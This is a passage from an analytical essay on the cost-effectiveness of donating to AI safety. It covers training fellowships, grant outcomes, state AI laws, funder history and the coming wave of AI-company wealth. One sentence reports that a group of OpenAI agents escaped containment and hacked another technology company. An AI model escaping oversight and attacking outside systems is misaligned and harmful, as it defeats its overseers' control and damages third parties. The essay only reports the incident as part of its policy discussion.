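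Both explanations may apply. Berger sees the GiveWell grants as "a modestly valuable additional form of worldview diversification", because they are safer and rest on better evidence than much of what Coefficient Giving funds. His colleague Otis Reid thinks the comparison of minimums already covers those advantages. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on its impact in AI. It can give GiveWell another billion dollars with very little extra work, but its own staff have to find and investigate each new AI project.

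## What have donations to AI causes achieved, and have some done harm?

Coefficient Giving committed more than $500 million to technical AI safety, security and training in 2024 and 2025. Every estimate of the lives such money saves per dollar depends on how much it lowers the risk of catastrophe, and nobody has measured that. If a catastrophe doesn't happen, we can't tell whether a grant prevented it or it was never going to happen.

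The available evidence covers earlier steps, such as how many researchers a programme trains and how many papers they write. Changes in law or company practice are closer to what donors want, but they have many causes, so it is harder to tell how much one group's money contributed.

### Training researchers

The research fellowship MATS has published more about its results than most training programs. In a 2026 recruitment post, MATS reports 446 fellows over four years and more than 150 papers, and says that around 10% of its alumni have co-founded AI safety startups. One is Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior. Apollo's co-founder Marius Hobbhahn says the organization would not exist without MATS. If a few organizations like Apollo account for most of a fellowship's value, figures for the average fellow won't reflect most of that value.

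The most detailed figures come from a 2024 survey of the first four programmes. MATS got replies from 72 alumni, or 46%, and 78% of them were doing alignment research, either in a job or independently. The share among all alumni could be anywhere from 36% to 90%, depending on how many of those who didn't reply were doing such work. Most respondents had published something since joining, most often a post on LessWrong. Asked about those publications, 78% said they "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS, but that figure combines two quite different answers. And 30% would have taken part without a stipend, so they were probably keen enough to find another way into the field.

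People who are doing well are also more likely to answer. An analysis of a later survey with 123 replies treats the results as an upper bound on what MATS achieves.

Other programmes publish less. Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, audited 17 of them and estimated total spending on such programmes at $70 million or more. None had published a comparison with similar people who did not take part. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims, and only one gave its full cost per outcome. BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses and has raised $35 million, advertises that 25% of its graduates get "impactful roles" within six months, but doesn't define the term.

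A high placement rate can overstate a programme's effect, as Thomas-Walters points out, because graduates might have entered the field anyway and employers might have hired someone else just as good. Suppose a programme trains ten people at MATS's price of $40,800 each, and eight go into AI safety. If five of them would have done so anyway, and employers would have filled two of the other three jobs equally well, the programme has added one researcher for $408,000.

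A cheap study could answer the first question. Programmes score their applicants and reject most of them. MATS, for example, made about 120 offers to about 2,200 applicants for summer 2026. Thomas-Walters proposes checking how many people just above and just below the cutoff work on AI safety 18 months later. Differences between scores that close are mostly luck, so a large gap between the groups would suggest that the programme made the difference. Most programmes are too small to detect such a gap alone and would need to pool their data. The study would also provide little evidence about the strongest fellows, who score far above the cutoff and may do most of the good.

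Ryan Kidd, one of MATS's leaders, replied in the comments that MATS mainly tries to get talented people into the field sooner, whether or not they would have joined eventually. In the 2024 survey, 24% of respondents said MATS had brought a publication forward by at least a month. Kidd added that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS's impact in detail but had not published the results. When another reader suggested awarding some places by lottery, Kidd objected that advanced AI may be only a few years away and every cohort matters. That is a fair reason to avoid a lottery, but Thomas-Walters's study wouldn't need one, because it would use decisions that programmes have already made.

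### A model of what students go on to do

A funder can't wait decades to see what students achieve, so the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, tried to model it in *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* (2023). The paper measures benefits in quality-adjusted research years. One unit is a year's work by a research scientist of average ability, at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as making models resist inputs designed to fool them. A year counts for more if the work is more relevant or the researcher is more able.

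In the simplest version of the model, a programme spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist and would then work for 58 years on safety instead of something unrelated. That comes to 10 × 0.02 × 58, or 11.6 expected research years. The full model also includes the chance that people leave AI, and it discounts research by 20% for each year it is delayed, because early work does more to shape a young field. At that rate, research done ten years from now counts for about a tenth as much as research done today.

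| Programme | Cost | Adjusted research years | Cost per adjusted year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | $2,900 |
| One talented scientist for a year | $500,000 | 84 | $6,000 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | $7,000 |
| One PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | $29,000 |
| MLSS, a summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | $52,000 |
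| Atlas Fellowship for high-school students | $9 million | 43 | $210,000 |

The prices look low because the model counts one year of work as many. The scientist's year counts as 84 because the model assumes the scientist is ten times as able as average and works on a topic ten times as relevant as the standard one.

The Center calls its assumptions "first-pass guesses", and it had not discussed its assumptions about Atlas with the fellowship's main organizers. Allowing for productivity, career changes and the 20% discount cut the estimated benefit of the stipends by a factor of about 50. The student group ranks first if the discount is very high and joint last if it is very low. The model estimates only research years, so a donor still has to guess how much each one reduces the risk.

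The Center published an unflattering estimate of its own course, MLSS, which few organizations do. By then it had already replaced the course with another that it expected to be more cost-effective. According to the model, a dollar spent on MLSS bought about half as much research as a dollar spent on a PhD student and a ninth as much as a dollar spent on the scientist, mainly because the course did little to change which topics its students would later work on.

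### Small grants, two years later

The Long-Term Future Fund pools donations and makes grants, many of them to individuals, for work on AI and other long-term risks. In its April 2019 round, the fund gave $875,150 to 21 recipients. Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, looked up the outcomes of 23 grants, worth $803,650 in total, from that round and the one before.

Eleven grants, with 41% of the money, had done as well as expected or better. Three had disappointed and three had failed. Sempere found too little information online to judge the remaining six, which had 36% of the money. He spent only a short time on each grant, and when he followed up, he learned that some grantees who seemed to have produced nothing had done work that was unpublished or hard to find. Grantees who had done similar work before seemed to have done significantly better.

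One of the successes was a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos explaining AI alignment. His videos averaged about 20,000 views at the time, and the nine he made in the next two years averaged 107,000. Sempere put the cost at about 7 cents a view, assuming a grant of that size every year, and thought even 30 cents would be cheap. But Miles also had income from viewers, and his audience might have grown without the grant. Sempere doubted that anyone could easily measure whether the videos led viewers to become researchers or donors.

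A $50,000 grant to a community center in Moscow had a more modest result. The center's organizer said the money kept it open until 2020, when it began to support itself. Sempere judged that the grant had met expectations, although the case for the center's impact had changed little in three years.

Sempere didn't name the failed grants, partly because public criticism could hurt people who had taken reasonable risks. That is considerate, but it prevents other donors from learning what went wrong.

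### A vetoed bill and the laws that followed

A much larger project failed publicly in 2024, when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill that would have made AI companies liable for serious harm caused by their models. The Center for AI Safety had helped sponsor the bill that year. According to *The Past and Future of AI Safety*, an article attacking the bill, the Center had by then received nearly $10 million from Open Philanthropy and "drafted the bill in all but name".

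Newsom also asked a group of experts to study how the state should regulate AI, and their report shaped the next bill, SB 53, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*. He signed it in September 2025, saying it would protect the public without holding back innovation (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). The law requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns.

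Three advocacy groups sponsored California's SB 53: Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. Encode says it helped pass the law, and its donors include the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, two major funders of AI causes. But in a press release, Encode (2025) credits many of the bill's July amendments to the state's experts. Anthropic and labor groups also supported the bill. Industry groups such as the Chamber of Progress opposed it (California State Assembly, 2025).

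Lawmakers weakened the bill before it passed. According to a later analysis by the California State Assembly, they cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the new law. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that the alleged violation was embarrassing because the law requires so little. A company can write its own safety plan and change it later, as long as it follows the plan and doesn't lie about it.

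That summer, OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped containment and hacked another technology company. According to Mission Local, the governor's officials said the incident did not trigger SB 53.

A weak law can still lead to a stronger one. New York passed a similar law in late 2025 that requires one independent audit when a developer first becomes large enough to qualify. Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law that requires an audit every year. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reports that Scott Wisor of the advocacy group Secure AI helped shape the Illinois law. The industry group TechNet objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. Wisor says the audits only check whether a company follows its own safety plan, which may be a bad one.

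OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, and it passed the state House unanimously. Some version of it might have passed without donor-funded advocates, though it might not have required annual audits. Suppose a group's work raised the chance of passage from 60% to 70% (both figures are invented). The group could then claim credit for a tenth of whatever the law achieves. The law does not take effect until 2028, so its effects are not yet known.

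Encode also says it improved the terms on which OpenAI became a for-profit company. It filed a court brief and helped lead a campaign to keep the company under its nonprofit's control and get more money for the nonprofit. But two state attorneys general were negotiating with OpenAI at the same time, so it is hard to say how much difference the campaign made.

### DeepMind and OpenAI

Some people who worry about AI think their own movement has done harm by bringing advanced AI closer. The Singularity Institute started out trying to speed up AI and turned to its risks in 2005, according to Campos and Schiff in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*. Its earliest donors therefore funded nearly the opposite of what its later donors wanted.

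Campos and Schiff also describe how Yudkowsky introduced Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, the founders of DeepMind, to Peter Thiel, the Institute's main donor. Thiel became the first investor in DeepMind, which was the first company to make human-level general AI its stated goal. Google bought it in 2014. The following year, Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI, partly because they feared that Google would control the technology.

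If the introduction sped up AI even slightly, the harm could be large. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that the total amount of safety research doubles every two years and each doubling removes 5% of a 10% risk of extinction. If advanced AI arrives a month sooner, researchers lose a twenty-fourth of a doubling. That raises the risk by about 0.02 percentage points, which means 1.7 million more deaths in expectation.

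But the introduction may not have sped up AI development. Hassabis and Legg were talented founders who could probably have found another investor, and other companies were soon investing heavily in the same methods. The introduction may also have done some good by connecting a leading AI company with people who took the risks seriously. Campos and Schiff note that researchers and policymakers still use ideas that the Institute helped develop, such as alignment.

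Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was more deliberate. In 2017, it committed $30 million over three years, and Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership, which would give it some influence over how OpenAI handled safety. Two of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, worked at OpenAI at the time.

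The grant was large for OpenAI at the time. OpenAI says it received about $130 million in donations as a nonprofit, so Open Philanthropy provided nearly a quarter of that. But in 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm and raised $1 billion from Microsoft. Critics argue that the grant helped an AI company grow and made it look trustworthy to researchers who cared about safety. Defenders can reply that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere, and that a seat on the board was worth having.

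The board did have some power. In November 2023, after Karnofsky had left, it fired Altman, the chief executive. Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee, was among the directors who voted to remove him. Most of OpenAI's staff threatened to quit, and Altman was back within five days. Employees and investors turned out to have more influence than a funder could have bought through the board.

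### When safety work helps the companies

Safety research can also speed up AI by making it more useful. In the best-known example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give the kind people prefer. Christiano and other safety researchers helped develop the method, and OpenAI later used it to turn a language model into ChatGPT, which set off a rush of investment. People who work on AI safety still disagree about whether the method has done more good than harm.

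Its defenders argue that companies needed some way to make models follow instructions and would have found one soon anyway. If so, the researchers sped up AI only slightly, and companies got a better method of control than they might have chosen themselves. But a donor who discounts the harms because a method would have appeared anyway has to discount the benefits for the same reason.

Training programmes face a similar problem. Three respondents to the MATS survey, about 4%, said they now worked on making AI more capable. Two of them worked on the early stages of training models at Anthropic, and one of the three also worked on alignment (MATS). Another respondent said MATS had led them to move into technical research, but was less than 70% sure that the move was for the better.

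Advocacy can backfire too. Michael Dickens, who reviewed AI policy work for Rethink Priorities, thinks that much past advocacy did harm because it told people how important AI would be, which encouraged them to build it. He thinks advocates can avoid this by talking about the danger of AI instead of its power. But he says that people he respects expect advocacy to backfire by default, and that he doesn't understand why.

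Working with safety groups can also make a company look more responsible than it is. A company that employs safety researchers and supports mild laws can argue that it doesn't need stricter ones. But a group that refuses to deal with companies loses access to them and may lose votes for the laws it supports. Anthropic's support probably made SB 53 easier to pass, but Anthropic can also cite that support when people ask for tougher rules.

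### How a chance of harm changes the estimate

Suppose a $10 million project has a 10% chance of lowering the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points. Success would save an expected 830,000 lives, so the project would save an expected 83,000, at about $120 each. The same money would save 2,000 lives at the GiveWell benchmark. Now suppose the project could also backfire and raise the risk by the same amount.

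| Chance that the project backfires | Expected lives saved | Multiple of the GiveWell benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83,000 | 42 |
| 5% | 41,500 | 21 |
| 8% | 16,600 | 8 |
| 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 12% | −16,600 | −8 |

The project falls below the tenfold standard once the chance of harm passes about 7.6%. If a backfire would do twice as much damage as success would do good, the expected benefit disappears at 5%. Rethink Priorities assumes by default that 30% of the AI projects that have any effect do harm, which implies about a 4.3% chance of harm here. That leaves a multiple of 24, so a project that looks this good can still meet the standard with a moderate chance of harm. But a donor would have to tell a 4% chance from a 12% chance, and no record of past projects is good enough for that.

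Bed nets can do harm too. Mosquitoes may become resistant to the insecticide, for example, and some people use the nets for fishing. But studies that compare deaths with and without nets count all deaths in both groups, so any deaths the nets cause during the study already reduce the measured benefit.

### Cluelessness

Those studies last only a few years, but a donation may have effects for centuries. Cluelessness is the view that nobody can tell which acts do the most good, because their unknown long-term effects could be so much larger than the intended ones. The philosopher James Lenman illustrated it with a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman who turns out to be an ancestor of Hitler.

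Hilary Greaves, in "Cluelessness" (2016), argues that the unpredictable long-term effects of an act often give you no reason to change your decision. If you help someone across the road, you might delay a driver, which might change when a couple conceives a child and therefore who is alive a thousand years from now. But you have no reason to think that helping makes a future tyrant more likely than walking past does. These possibilities cancel out in expectation, so the expected good of helping is just the good you meant to do.

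Greaves thinks the serious problem arises when there are reasons on both sides and no good way to weigh them. A grant for safety research at an AI company might make its models easier to control, but it might also help the company sell them and develop new ones faster. There is no reason to expect these effects to cancel exactly. If the donor can't tell whether the chance of harm in the table is 5% or 15%, the estimated value could be strongly positive or strongly negative.

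The long-run effects of health charities are unclear too. Saving children affects how many people will live in later generations, and Greaves points out that a larger population could be good or bad for the future. A richer, healthier country may also produce more scientists, more pollution or more weapons. A longtermist who rejects AI causes because their long-run effects are unclear therefore can't assume that bed nets are a safer choice for the far future.

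But cluelessness weakens the case for the AI gift more than the case for nets if the donor gives some weight to people alive today. A $1,000 gift for nets in Congo averts about a quarter of a death within a few years, whatever happens later. If the unknown effects of both gifts average out to zero, that benefit remains. The AI gift has no comparable benefit, because its main purpose is to lower the risk of catastrophe, and it is unclear whether it does.

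Some AI projects have fewer obvious ways to backfire than others. For example, legal protection for employees who report dangers doesn't make models more capable or improve a company's products. It could still do harm, perhaps by making companies more secretive, but a donor can identify the main risk and look for signs of it.

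## How much does one more dollar add when billions are arriving?

Neglect used to be the easiest to defend of the five premises in the case for a small project. In 2015, MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had about $2 million a year between them, and a few thousand dollars could determine whether somebody wrote a paper. In 2026, Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit more than $1 billion to AI work, and the founders of one AI company have promised to give away about a hundred times that. AI may also be more dangerous than it was in 2015, but donors can't tell from the size of the danger what the next $1,000 will buy once other people have paid for the best projects.

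### From $120 a life to $1,200

Funders try to pay for the best projects first, so later money usually does less good. A common guess is that returns are logarithmic, which means that every doubling of total funding brings the same gain. If F is total funding and k is a constant, the total benefit is k × ln F plus some fixed amount, and the benefit of one more dollar is the slope of that curve:

benefit of the next dollar = k ÷ F

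Taking a field from $100 million to $200 million then does as much good as taking it from $1 billion to $2 billion, although the second step costs ten times as much. So when a field has ten times the funding, each further dollar does a tenth as much good. By this rule, a dollar given when the two institutes had $2 million a year between them did 500 times as much good as a dollar given to a field with $1 billion. The true ratio is probably smaller, because the first donors knew the least about what would help.

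Suppose the next dollar given today saves lives at $120 each, as in the earlier example of a $100 million programme. If funding then grows tenfold and returns are logarithmic, the cost of saving a life rises to $1,200. That is still about four times as good as nets at $5,000 per life, but it no longer meets the tenfold standard.

Returns could also fall more slowly or more quickly than this. In the table, the slow version divides a dollar's value by the square root of the growth in funding, and the fast version divides it by the square of that growth.

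| Growth in funding | Cost per life, slow decline | Cost per life, logarithmic | Cost per life, fast decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $120 | $120 | $120 |
| Twofold | $170 | $240 | $480 |
| Tenfold | $380 | $1,200 | $12,000 |
| Hundredfold | $1,200 | $12,000 | $1.2 million |

If returns are logarithmic, the gift stops meeting the tenfold standard of $500 a life once funding has grown about fourfold. The threshold is 17-fold growth if returns decline slowly and only twofold if they decline fast.

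Nobody has measured how quickly returns fall as AI safety funding grows. They might fall slowly if new money creates new things to fund, for instance because this year's trainees start next year's organizations or because researchers can afford large experiments. They might fall quickly if funders compete for the same few hundred people and push up their pay. If doubling the field's budget raised pay by half, the extra money would buy only a third more work.

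Research accumulates, so the total funding that matters for it is closer to everything ever spent on it than to one year's spending. Suppose the field has spent $3 billion so far and spends $10 billion next year instead of $1 billion. Annual funding is ten times as high, but the running total is $13 billion instead of $4 billion, so the price rises only to $390 a life. Past spending helps a campaign for a particular bill much less, and extra money this year could use up the good opportunities sooner.

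### When a gift only saves another funder money

The formula assumes that a donation adds to the total, but sometimes it doesn't. Suppose a safety charity needs $1 million for next year, and a large funder has decided to cover whatever other donors don't. If a small donor gives $1,000, the large funder gives $999,000 instead of $1 million, and the charity does what it would have done anyway. This is displacement, and in effect the donor has given $1,000 to the large funder.

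What the gift achieves then depends on what the large funder does with the money it saves:

- It might pay for its next-best AI project. If that project saves lives at $1,200 each, the gift saves 0.8 lives, where the donor had hoped for about eight at $120 each.
- It might give the $1,000 to health charities at GiveWell's minimum standard, which costs about $11,000 per death averted. The gift then averts less than a tenth of a death.
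- It might leave the money invested and never spend it, in which case the gift does nothing.

GiveWell adjusts for this in its estimates for nets, but most of the AI estimates in earlier sections don't, even though one funder is far more dominant in AI safety. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, wrote in early 2025 that many organizations in the field got around 80% of their budget from what is now Coefficient Giving.

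A donor can rarely be certain that a gift will displace a large funder's money. If there is a 70% chance that the large funder would have filled the gap, and it would instead spend that money elsewhere at $1,200 per life saved, the $1,000 gift saves about 3.1 lives in expectation, at roughly $320 each. A gift can also attract money, because a funder that refuses to pay more than half of any budget can give another $1,000 for every $1,000 the charity raises from others. A donor can ask the charity whether a gift would displace other funding or attract it, although a charity that wants the gift has an incentive to give an optimistic answer.

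### What is in hand and what people have promised

Coefficient Giving's technical safety team made about $40 million in grants in 2024 and over $140 million in 2025. The larger totals given earlier include these grants as well as money for security and training. Todd estimated that Coefficient Giving supplied more than half of all philanthropic money for AI safety. If that still holds, its $1 billion for 2026 would put the total between $1 billion and $2 billion.

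The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has far more than that. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the foundation's tax filing, which put its stake at $167 billion at the end of 2025, more than the Gates Foundation has. But nearly all of it is OpenAI equity or rights to more shares, and the foundation gave away only about $41 million that year, or 0.025% of its assets. Its giving has since sped up. 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report on the same filing, says the foundation approved $1 billion in grant commitments in the last eight months of the following year and has paid out several hundred million. US law requires private foundations to give away roughly 5% of their assets each year. The OpenAI Foundation is not a private foundation, but at that rate it would give away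 more than $8 billion a year.

This money already belongs to a charity, so no founder can change their mind about donating it, but we don't yet know what it will pay for. One of the OpenAI Foundation's three initial priorities, "AI resilience", includes technical work on reducing AI's risks, and another is curing diseases. Some of its grants are for work that few people would count as preventing a catastrophe. For example, OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announces $50 million for 163 American nonprofits to explore how AI might help with local services, arts and journalism.

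Anthropic's money is at an earlier stage. The company's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. That 80% was worth $112 billion at the offering price, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). But *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the company's filing describes the pledges as voluntary and revocable and doesn't specify when the money would be given or to whom.

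Anthropic is also setting up a Public Benefit Fund. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5% of the company's shares to the fund, subject to stockholder approval, and lets the board add 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a baseline. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, 5% is worth $75 billion. Anthropic will own the fund outright. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) noted that the company had not yet disclosed who would oversee the fund or receive the money.

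Employees may give on a similar scale. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that about half of them take part in the company's donation matching, which once added three dollars for every dollar early hires donated. Anthropic says the fund and earlier pledges together commit about 20% of its shares. The fund accounts for 5% and the founders for about 7.5%, so roughly the remaining 7.5%, or $110 billion, presumably comes from employees and matching. Pollard reports that many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until next spring. Some shares may go into donor-advised funds. Employees can't take those shares back, but the funds don't have to pass the money on to a working charity.

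### How much might reach AI safety?

None of these donors has said what share will go to AI safety, so any figure is a guess. A starting point is a May estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving. The table is based on current AI safety funding of $1.5 billion a year, an assumed current marginal cost of $120 per life saved, and logarithmic returns on annual funding.

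| Share of the $37 billion that goes to AI safety | Total AI safety funding per year | Cost per life for the next dollar | Multiple of the GiveWell benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1.9 billion | $150 | 33 |
| 10% | $5.2 billion | $420 | 12 |
| 25% | $10.8 billion | $860 | 6 |

The multiple falls below ten once the share passes about 13%.

There are reasons to expect a substantial share to go to AI safety. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* describes close ties between Anthropic's staff and effective altruism, the movement that built much of the AI safety field. (Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder.) Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, has written that its employees could be a major source of donations for nonprofits that might review the company's safety claims.

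That raises a conflict of interest, because a reviewer whose budget depends on Anthropic shareholders may hesitate to publish something that lowers the share price. METR told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, whereas the research group Epoch AI does accept money from large AI labs. So some of the work that AI wealth could most easily pay for may need other donors, and critics of the companies are unlikely to get much of that wealth.

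Other facts also make a share of a few percent, perhaps up to 10%, seem more likely than 25%. Anthropic's main example for its fund is helping workers whose jobs AI disrupts, and the company keeps safety research in-house. Its employees also give to political campaigns, global health and animal welfare. Even Coefficient Giving, which takes AI risk more seriously than almost any other large funder, put only about a third of its 2025 money into technical safety, security and training.

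The starting cost of saving a life matters more than any of this. If it is $32, the median estimate for technical safety research, the next dollar would still do over 20 times as much good as a dollar spent on nets, even in the bottom row of the table. If it is about $12,000, Greaves and MacAskill's estimate when only people alive today count, the gift was already worse than nets before the new money arrived.

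### Are grantmakers scarcer than money?

Some people in the field think money stopped being the main constraint some time ago. Julian Hazell, who works at Coefficient Giving, estimates that 30 to 60 people worldwide seriously evaluate AI safety grants. In late 2025, his organization's technical safety team had three grant investigators handling more than $140 million a year, or about $47 million each. At that rate, spending the $5.2 billion in the middle row of the table would take about 110 investigators, and Coefficient Giving has found it hard to hire qualified senior people.

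The best evidence for the shortage is what happened when that team grew. Its staff tripled in a year, its grants rose about three and a half times, and Hazell says the spread of impact per dollar stayed about the same. With logarithmic returns, the next dollar would have been worth less than a third as much. If he is right, good projects already existed, but nobody had had time to find them. But the grantmakers were rating their own choices, mostly before any results came in. Returns should also start to fall once somebody has read every promising proposal.

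Tyler John, who used to work at Coefficient Giving, has said he regularly saw proposals fail or wait too long because nobody had time to assess them, even though they were probably good enough to fund. People on both sides of the argument can cite this, because money was plentiful but such projects still went without it.

For a small donor, the important thing is why a project lacks money. Suppose a large funder receives 100 proposals, of which 20 are good. Its staff have time to read half, picked at random, and they judge perfectly, so they fund ten good projects and reject 40 bad ones. Only one in nine of the 90 unfunded proposals is good. But all ten good ones are among the 50 that nobody read, so a donor who can identify the unread proposals has a one in five chance of picking a good one. Real grantmakers make mistakes, and some of their rejects are good, but being rejected by Coefficient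 Giving is still a very different reason for lacking money than never being reviewed by it.

The donor still has to do the assessment that the large funder had no time for. A donor who knows the people or the subject may be able to do that well, but other donors would be choosing among projects of which, in this example, four out of five aren't worth funding. Paying for more grantmakers wouldn't solve the problem either, because Coefficient Giving can already afford their salaries.

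A shortage of organizations would be harder to fix than a shortage of grantmakers, since an evaluator can't fund a project that nobody has started. The field does not seem to lack people who want to join it. MATS, the research fellowship, turns away most of its applicants. At $40,800 for each additional fellow, another 100 places would cost about $4 million, or 0.4% of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit this year. Either large funders have overlooked a good use of their money, or something else, such as a lack of experienced mentors, limits how fast the programme can grow. Mentors take years to develop, and a sudden rise in donations can't speed that up much.

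Some work also stays short of money because large funders avoid it for legal or political reasons, however good it is.

### What happened to the FTX Future Fund

The field has counted on a fortune before. The Future Fund started in early 2022 to give away money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Within months it had promised more than $100 million, much of it for AI safety and other long-term risks, and people left paid jobs to start projects because they expected its support. That November FTX went bankrupt, the fund's staff resigned, and charities that were waiting for grants never got them. Some that had already received money had to give it back.

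Besides losing grants, the field now had more people competing for roughly its old income, so projects had to be better to get funded. Some of those people had made career decisions they couldn't easily reverse.

Unlike FTX, Anthropic sells a real product, and employees who give away shares they earned honestly needn't fear that a bankruptcy court will demand the gifts back, as Jeff Kaufman of the biosecurity group SecureBio told Transformer. But the value of the gifts can still fall. The founders' pledge was worth about $38 billion at February's valuation, $79 billion at the last private price before the flotation, and $112 billion at the offering price. The pledge itself didn't change in those nine months, and a return to February's valuation would cut its value by two-thirds.

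A donor can allow for this uncertainty by averaging the next dollar's value over the possible outcomes. Suppose AI safety funding is equally likely to grow tenfold or stay where it is. With logarithmic returns, the next dollar keeps all its value if funding stays the same and a tenth of it if funding grows, so on average it keeps 55%, and the price is about $220 a life. The donor would overstate the price at $1,200 by treating the growth as certain, or at $660 by using the average growth, which is 5.5-fold.

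The promises also share a risk, a fall in the value of AI companies, even though they come from different donors. The OpenAI Foundation's assets are nearly all OpenAI equity, and the Anthropic pledges are in Anthropic stock. Pollard notes that Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main backer, was an early Anthropic investor, and that he and his wife, Cari Tuna, have moved their stake into a nonprofit. If investors lost confidence in AI, most of these fortunes would shrink at the same time, and AI safety would become neglected again within a few months.

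## What can a small donor fund that a large funder cannot?

Large funders can't legally fund some work, and they avoid other work to protect their reputations or because the project is too small to be worth their time. A good project that they pass over for these reasons might still badly need a small donor's $1,000. But some projects lack money because they aren't very good, and some of the funding gaps that people pointed to in early 2026 had begun to close by the end of the year.

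### Lobbying and advocacy

American tax law limits how much political work a charity can do. A 501(c)(3) organization, whose donors get a tax deduction, may lobby only a little and may not support candidates. A 501(c)(4) group may lobby without limit, but its donors get no deduction. Private foundations face stricter rules than other charities. Good Ventures, which provides most of Coefficient Giving's money, can't pay for election campaigns. A foundation that gives to a 501(c)(4) has to restrict the grant to permitted purposes and track how the group spends it, and many foundations prefer to avoid that work.

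Most donor-advised funds and company matching schemes exclude these groups too. Anthropic matches only gifts to 501(c)(3) charities, so an early employee who gave $1,000 to a lobbying group would have passed up $3,000 in matching money.

In 2026, some people who advise AI donors concluded that individuals should move their gifts from research to lobbying. They pointed out that the largest 501(c)(4) in AI safety spent $310,000 in 2025, while the AI industry spent more than $100 million on federal lobbying. They also argued that safety research protects people only if companies use it, and that a law can require companies to do so.

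Those figures compare a whole industry with a single group, and industry lobbyists work on many AI issues unrelated to catastrophe. Advocates of stronger safeguards have also raised more money since then. One such group, Public First Action, had raised $80 million by the end of June 2026. Transformer's *Anthropic*, a running tally of political gifts, puts Anthropic's donations to the group at $40 million. Smaller groups may still need money, but not all of them accept small donations. ControlAI, which has briefed more than 250 lawmakers in four countries about extinction risk, accepts only donations of $100,000 or more.

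Tax status may also be a poor guide to which groups are short of money. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, has 501(c)(3) charities that any foundation could support, but few large funders like that kind of advocacy. A donor also can't easily tell which lobbyists are effective, since much of their work happens in private meetings.

The lost deduction matters less to small donors than to rich ones. Someone with an income of $5 million who gives $1 million to a charity saves about $341,000 in federal tax, so the gift costs them $659,000. If they gave $659,000 to a 501(c)(4) instead, each dollar would have to do 1.5 times as much good to match the gift to charity. Since 2026, donors who itemize can't deduct gifts up to 0.5% of their income. That is $1,000 for someone who earns $200,000, so a $1,000 gift costs them the same either way. Donors who don't itemize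 can deduct up to $1,000, which saves $220 in the 22% tax bracket. For them, a dollar to a 501(c)(4) has to do about 1.3 times as much good.

### Capped gifts to candidates

Federal law lets one person give a candidate for Congress $3,500 per election, or $7,000 for a primary and a general election together. The limit is the same however rich the donor is, so a campaign needs at least 143 donors to raise $1 million in direct gifts. A small gift is therefore less likely than elsewhere to replace money a large funder would have given, because no large funder can cover the shortfall.

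Anyone who wants to spend more can give to a super PAC, a committee that may raise and spend any amount but may not coordinate with the candidate. Candidates prefer direct gifts because they can spend the money on staff and rallies as well as on their own message. Broadcasters also have to offer candidates, but not super PACs, their lowest advertising rates near an election. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* reports that Anthropic employees had made 302 direct gifts by the end of March 2026, worth more than $880,000, with a median of $3,500. OpenAI employees had given more than $300,000.

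Anthropic's staff gave the most to two Democrats who had written state AI laws. Alex Bores was an author of New York's, and Scott Wiener wrote California's SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047. The table's figures for staff gifts come from Mission Local and run to June. The figures for outside spending on Bores's race come from Stan (2026), *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. The figures for total spending behind each candidate in Wiener's race come from Zhou and Gilman (2026), *Scott Wiener’s experience, money, head start put Connie Chan in a hole*.

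| | Alex Bores, New York | Scott Wiener, San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| Direct gifts from Anthropic staff | $254,000 | $200,000 |
| Direct gifts from OpenAI staff | $86,000 | $93,000 |
| Larger spending in support | About $15 million from Public First | At least $18 million in total |
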